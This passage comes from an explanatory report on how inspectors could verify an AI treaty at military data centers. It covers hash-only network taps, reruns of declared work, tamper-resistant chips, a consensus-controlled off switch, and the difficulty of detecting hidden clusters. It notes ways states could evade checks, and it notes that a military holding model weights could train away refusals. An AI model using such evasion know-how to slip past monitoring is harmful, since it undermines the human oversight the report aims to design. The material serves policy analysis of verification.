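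Cankaya and colleagues have designed a device that gives inspectors only hashes, which are short codes calculated from data. Nobody can recover the data from its hash, but changing the data changes the hash. The operator keeps the original data and can watch the line to the inspectors to confirm that it carries only hashes. Inspectors can later pick some of the hashes and have a secure facility check that the data behind them came from declared work. If one record in a thousand were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one false record.

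The device does not yet exist, although Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration version in a few months. They designed it for data centers that serve outside customers, to stop an operator from sending out the results of hidden work. It would be less useful on a military base, where officers could use a forbidden model without sending anything off the site.

Inspectors would also rerun samples of declared work to check that it is real. The operator would keep a record of what every chip did, and the inspectors would repeat some of the jobs in another data center and compare the results. The site would pass if the record is accurate and leaves too few idle chip-hours for a large training run. Scher and Thiergart call a data center that both sides trust "a tall order". An army would have to load its secret code and data into a building that its rival also considers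 safe. AI computations also don't always give identical results when repeated, so inspectors would have to allow small differences, which a cheat might exploit.

### Trusted chips

The least intrusive check would be a secure processor attached to each AI chip. Scher and Thiergart describe one that could compare the chip's memory with the declared work and report only whether they matched. An enclosure would destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it. In November 2024 they thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips.

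Those two years have passed. Nvidia's H100 has a protected area that can prove some facts about the code it is running, but Ansari (2026) judged in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the technology needed more research before regulators could rely on it. In November, Kimpson and colleagues wrote that the tamper-resistant monitoring needed for such checks did not yet exist.

Both sides would also have to trust the chip. A rival could worry that the army had altered it to send false reports, and the army could worry that it contained a hidden way to spy. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey that found no single method can rule out such alterations by a very capable adversary.

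Article VII would allow a remote off switch, controlled by a council that would initially consist of the United States and China. The council would act by consensus, so neither country could switch off the other's military chips during a war. For the same reason, the council could not use the switch against either country if that country broke the treaty.

| Method | What inspectors learn | How ready it is | Main difficulty at a military site |
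|---|---|---|---|
| Slower links | How the chips are connected | Needs minor changes to existing equipment | Small groups of chips can still train |
| Power meters | When the chips do each kind of work | Researchers have tested it on single chips | Inspectors must supervise the recordings |
| Network taps | Hashes of the traffic | A design exists | Officers could use a hidden model on the site |
| Reruns | Whether declared jobs are real | Needs a data center both sides trust | Secret code and data must go there |
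| Trusted chips | Whether a chip did its declared work | Needs more research | Both sides must trust the chip |

All of the proposals use more than one method. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight of them and finds that those by Baker et al. and Harack et al. both combine inspectors and cameras with measurements on and off the chip. For a classified cluster, slower links and power meters look like the most practical starting point, because neither requires anyone to read the army's data. Inspectors would still have to visit to install the equipment, supervise the recordings and investigate alarms.

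### Training on secret data

Checks on the training runs that the treaty allows would expose more than a power meter would. Before any run above 10²² FLOP, a government would have to show the treaty's technical body all the code and training data. American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve the run in writing at the site. The body could also ask for copies of the model. Access logs and other safeguards would protect classified data, but it's hard to imagine the Pentagon showing a secret archive to an organisation that answers partly to China.

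A military could keep its most secret training runs small enough for a cluster that doesn't need declaring, as long as the model fitted into the chips' memory. A model with 100 billion weights could learn from about 17 billion fragments of text, enough for many secret reports, before reaching 10²² FLOP. Sixteen H100s could do that much computing in about a week.

### Forbidden uses of a finished model

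An inspector who knows that a cluster is running a finished model still doesn't know what people are asking it to do. One officer might ask for a summary of an intelligence report, and another for the design of a more powerful AI system. Both requests use the same weights on the same chips, and their power use would probably look similar. To tell them apart, somebody would have to read the requests or the answers, which are the secrets the army wants to protect.

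Scher and colleagues therefore consider it much easier to check that nobody is creating a new model than to check that nobody is using an existing one for dangerous work. This favors a rule that lets militaries keep their existing models but not train more powerful ones. Inspectors could enforce it by looking for training, without examining the requests sent to existing models.

In August 2025, Scher and colleagues saw no obvious sign that a finished model could help much in building superintelligence, but models have improved a great deal since then. Once a model can help substantially, inspectors will have to monitor inference at military sites too.

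Scher and Thiergart suggest two ways to check military facilities without human inspectors reading everything. Both sides could trust an AI system to examine the work and report only violations, but this depends on advances in AI that may not come. Alternatively, developers could train models to refuse to help break international agreements. For models like those of 2024, this is probably feasible with a few years of work. But the Pentagon has asked for models that seldom refuse, and a military that has the weights could train the refusals away.

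### Spies, hidden sites and cheaper training

Military officers would worry, with good reason, that the inspectors or their instruments were spying. Gargiulo and Kulp note that researchers have used similar physical signals to recover the weights of AI models and to reconstruct users' text. An agreement could reduce this risk by requiring meters that take fewer readings, since Gargiulo and Kulp's software worked almost as well with 256 times fewer. Someone would still have to test whether this also protects military secrets.

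*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) argues that governments accept intrusive inspections when they are frightened enough. Many let in the International Atomic Energy Agency because they believed nuclear war threatened everyone. But those inspections apply mainly to countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons, and the United States and China kept their arsenals.

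START I is a closer precedent because it covered the superpowers' own weapons. Inspectors made hundreds of visits in the treaty's first few years, and both sides shared nearly all the data that their missiles transmitted during test flights. Inspectors could count missiles and leave, but a data center needs constant monitoring because it can switch to a different job in seconds.

Checks at declared sites also cannot detect an undeclared cluster. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this the weakest part of any such agreement. Satellites can usually find data centers with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents, but smaller ones are much harder to find. If a government hides its chips, even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents might escape notice.

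The main proposal for dealing with hidden sites is to track new chips from the few factories that can make them, so that those sites can't grow. That doesn't help with existing chips, perhaps a million of which have no known owner. Lighter checks at declared military sites might help a little, since an army that can keep its secrets at a declared site has less reason to build a hidden one.

Better algorithms make all of this harder. If the computing needed for a given level of ability keeps falling by two-thirds each year, a run that now takes 10,000 chips 28 hours would take them about three hours two years from now. Koopmanschap and Barten reply that monitors at declared sites watch each chip, so they would still work on smaller training runs, although inspectors would have more sites to cover. Kimpson's three-second alarm supports their point about smaller runs. Hidden sites would become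 a bigger problem because they could be smaller.

Scher and colleagues propose slowing the trend by banning research that makes training cheaper. To enforce the ban, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers and place auditors inside high-risk organisations. If one of those organisations were a military laboratory, the auditors could learn far more about its work than they would from a power meter.
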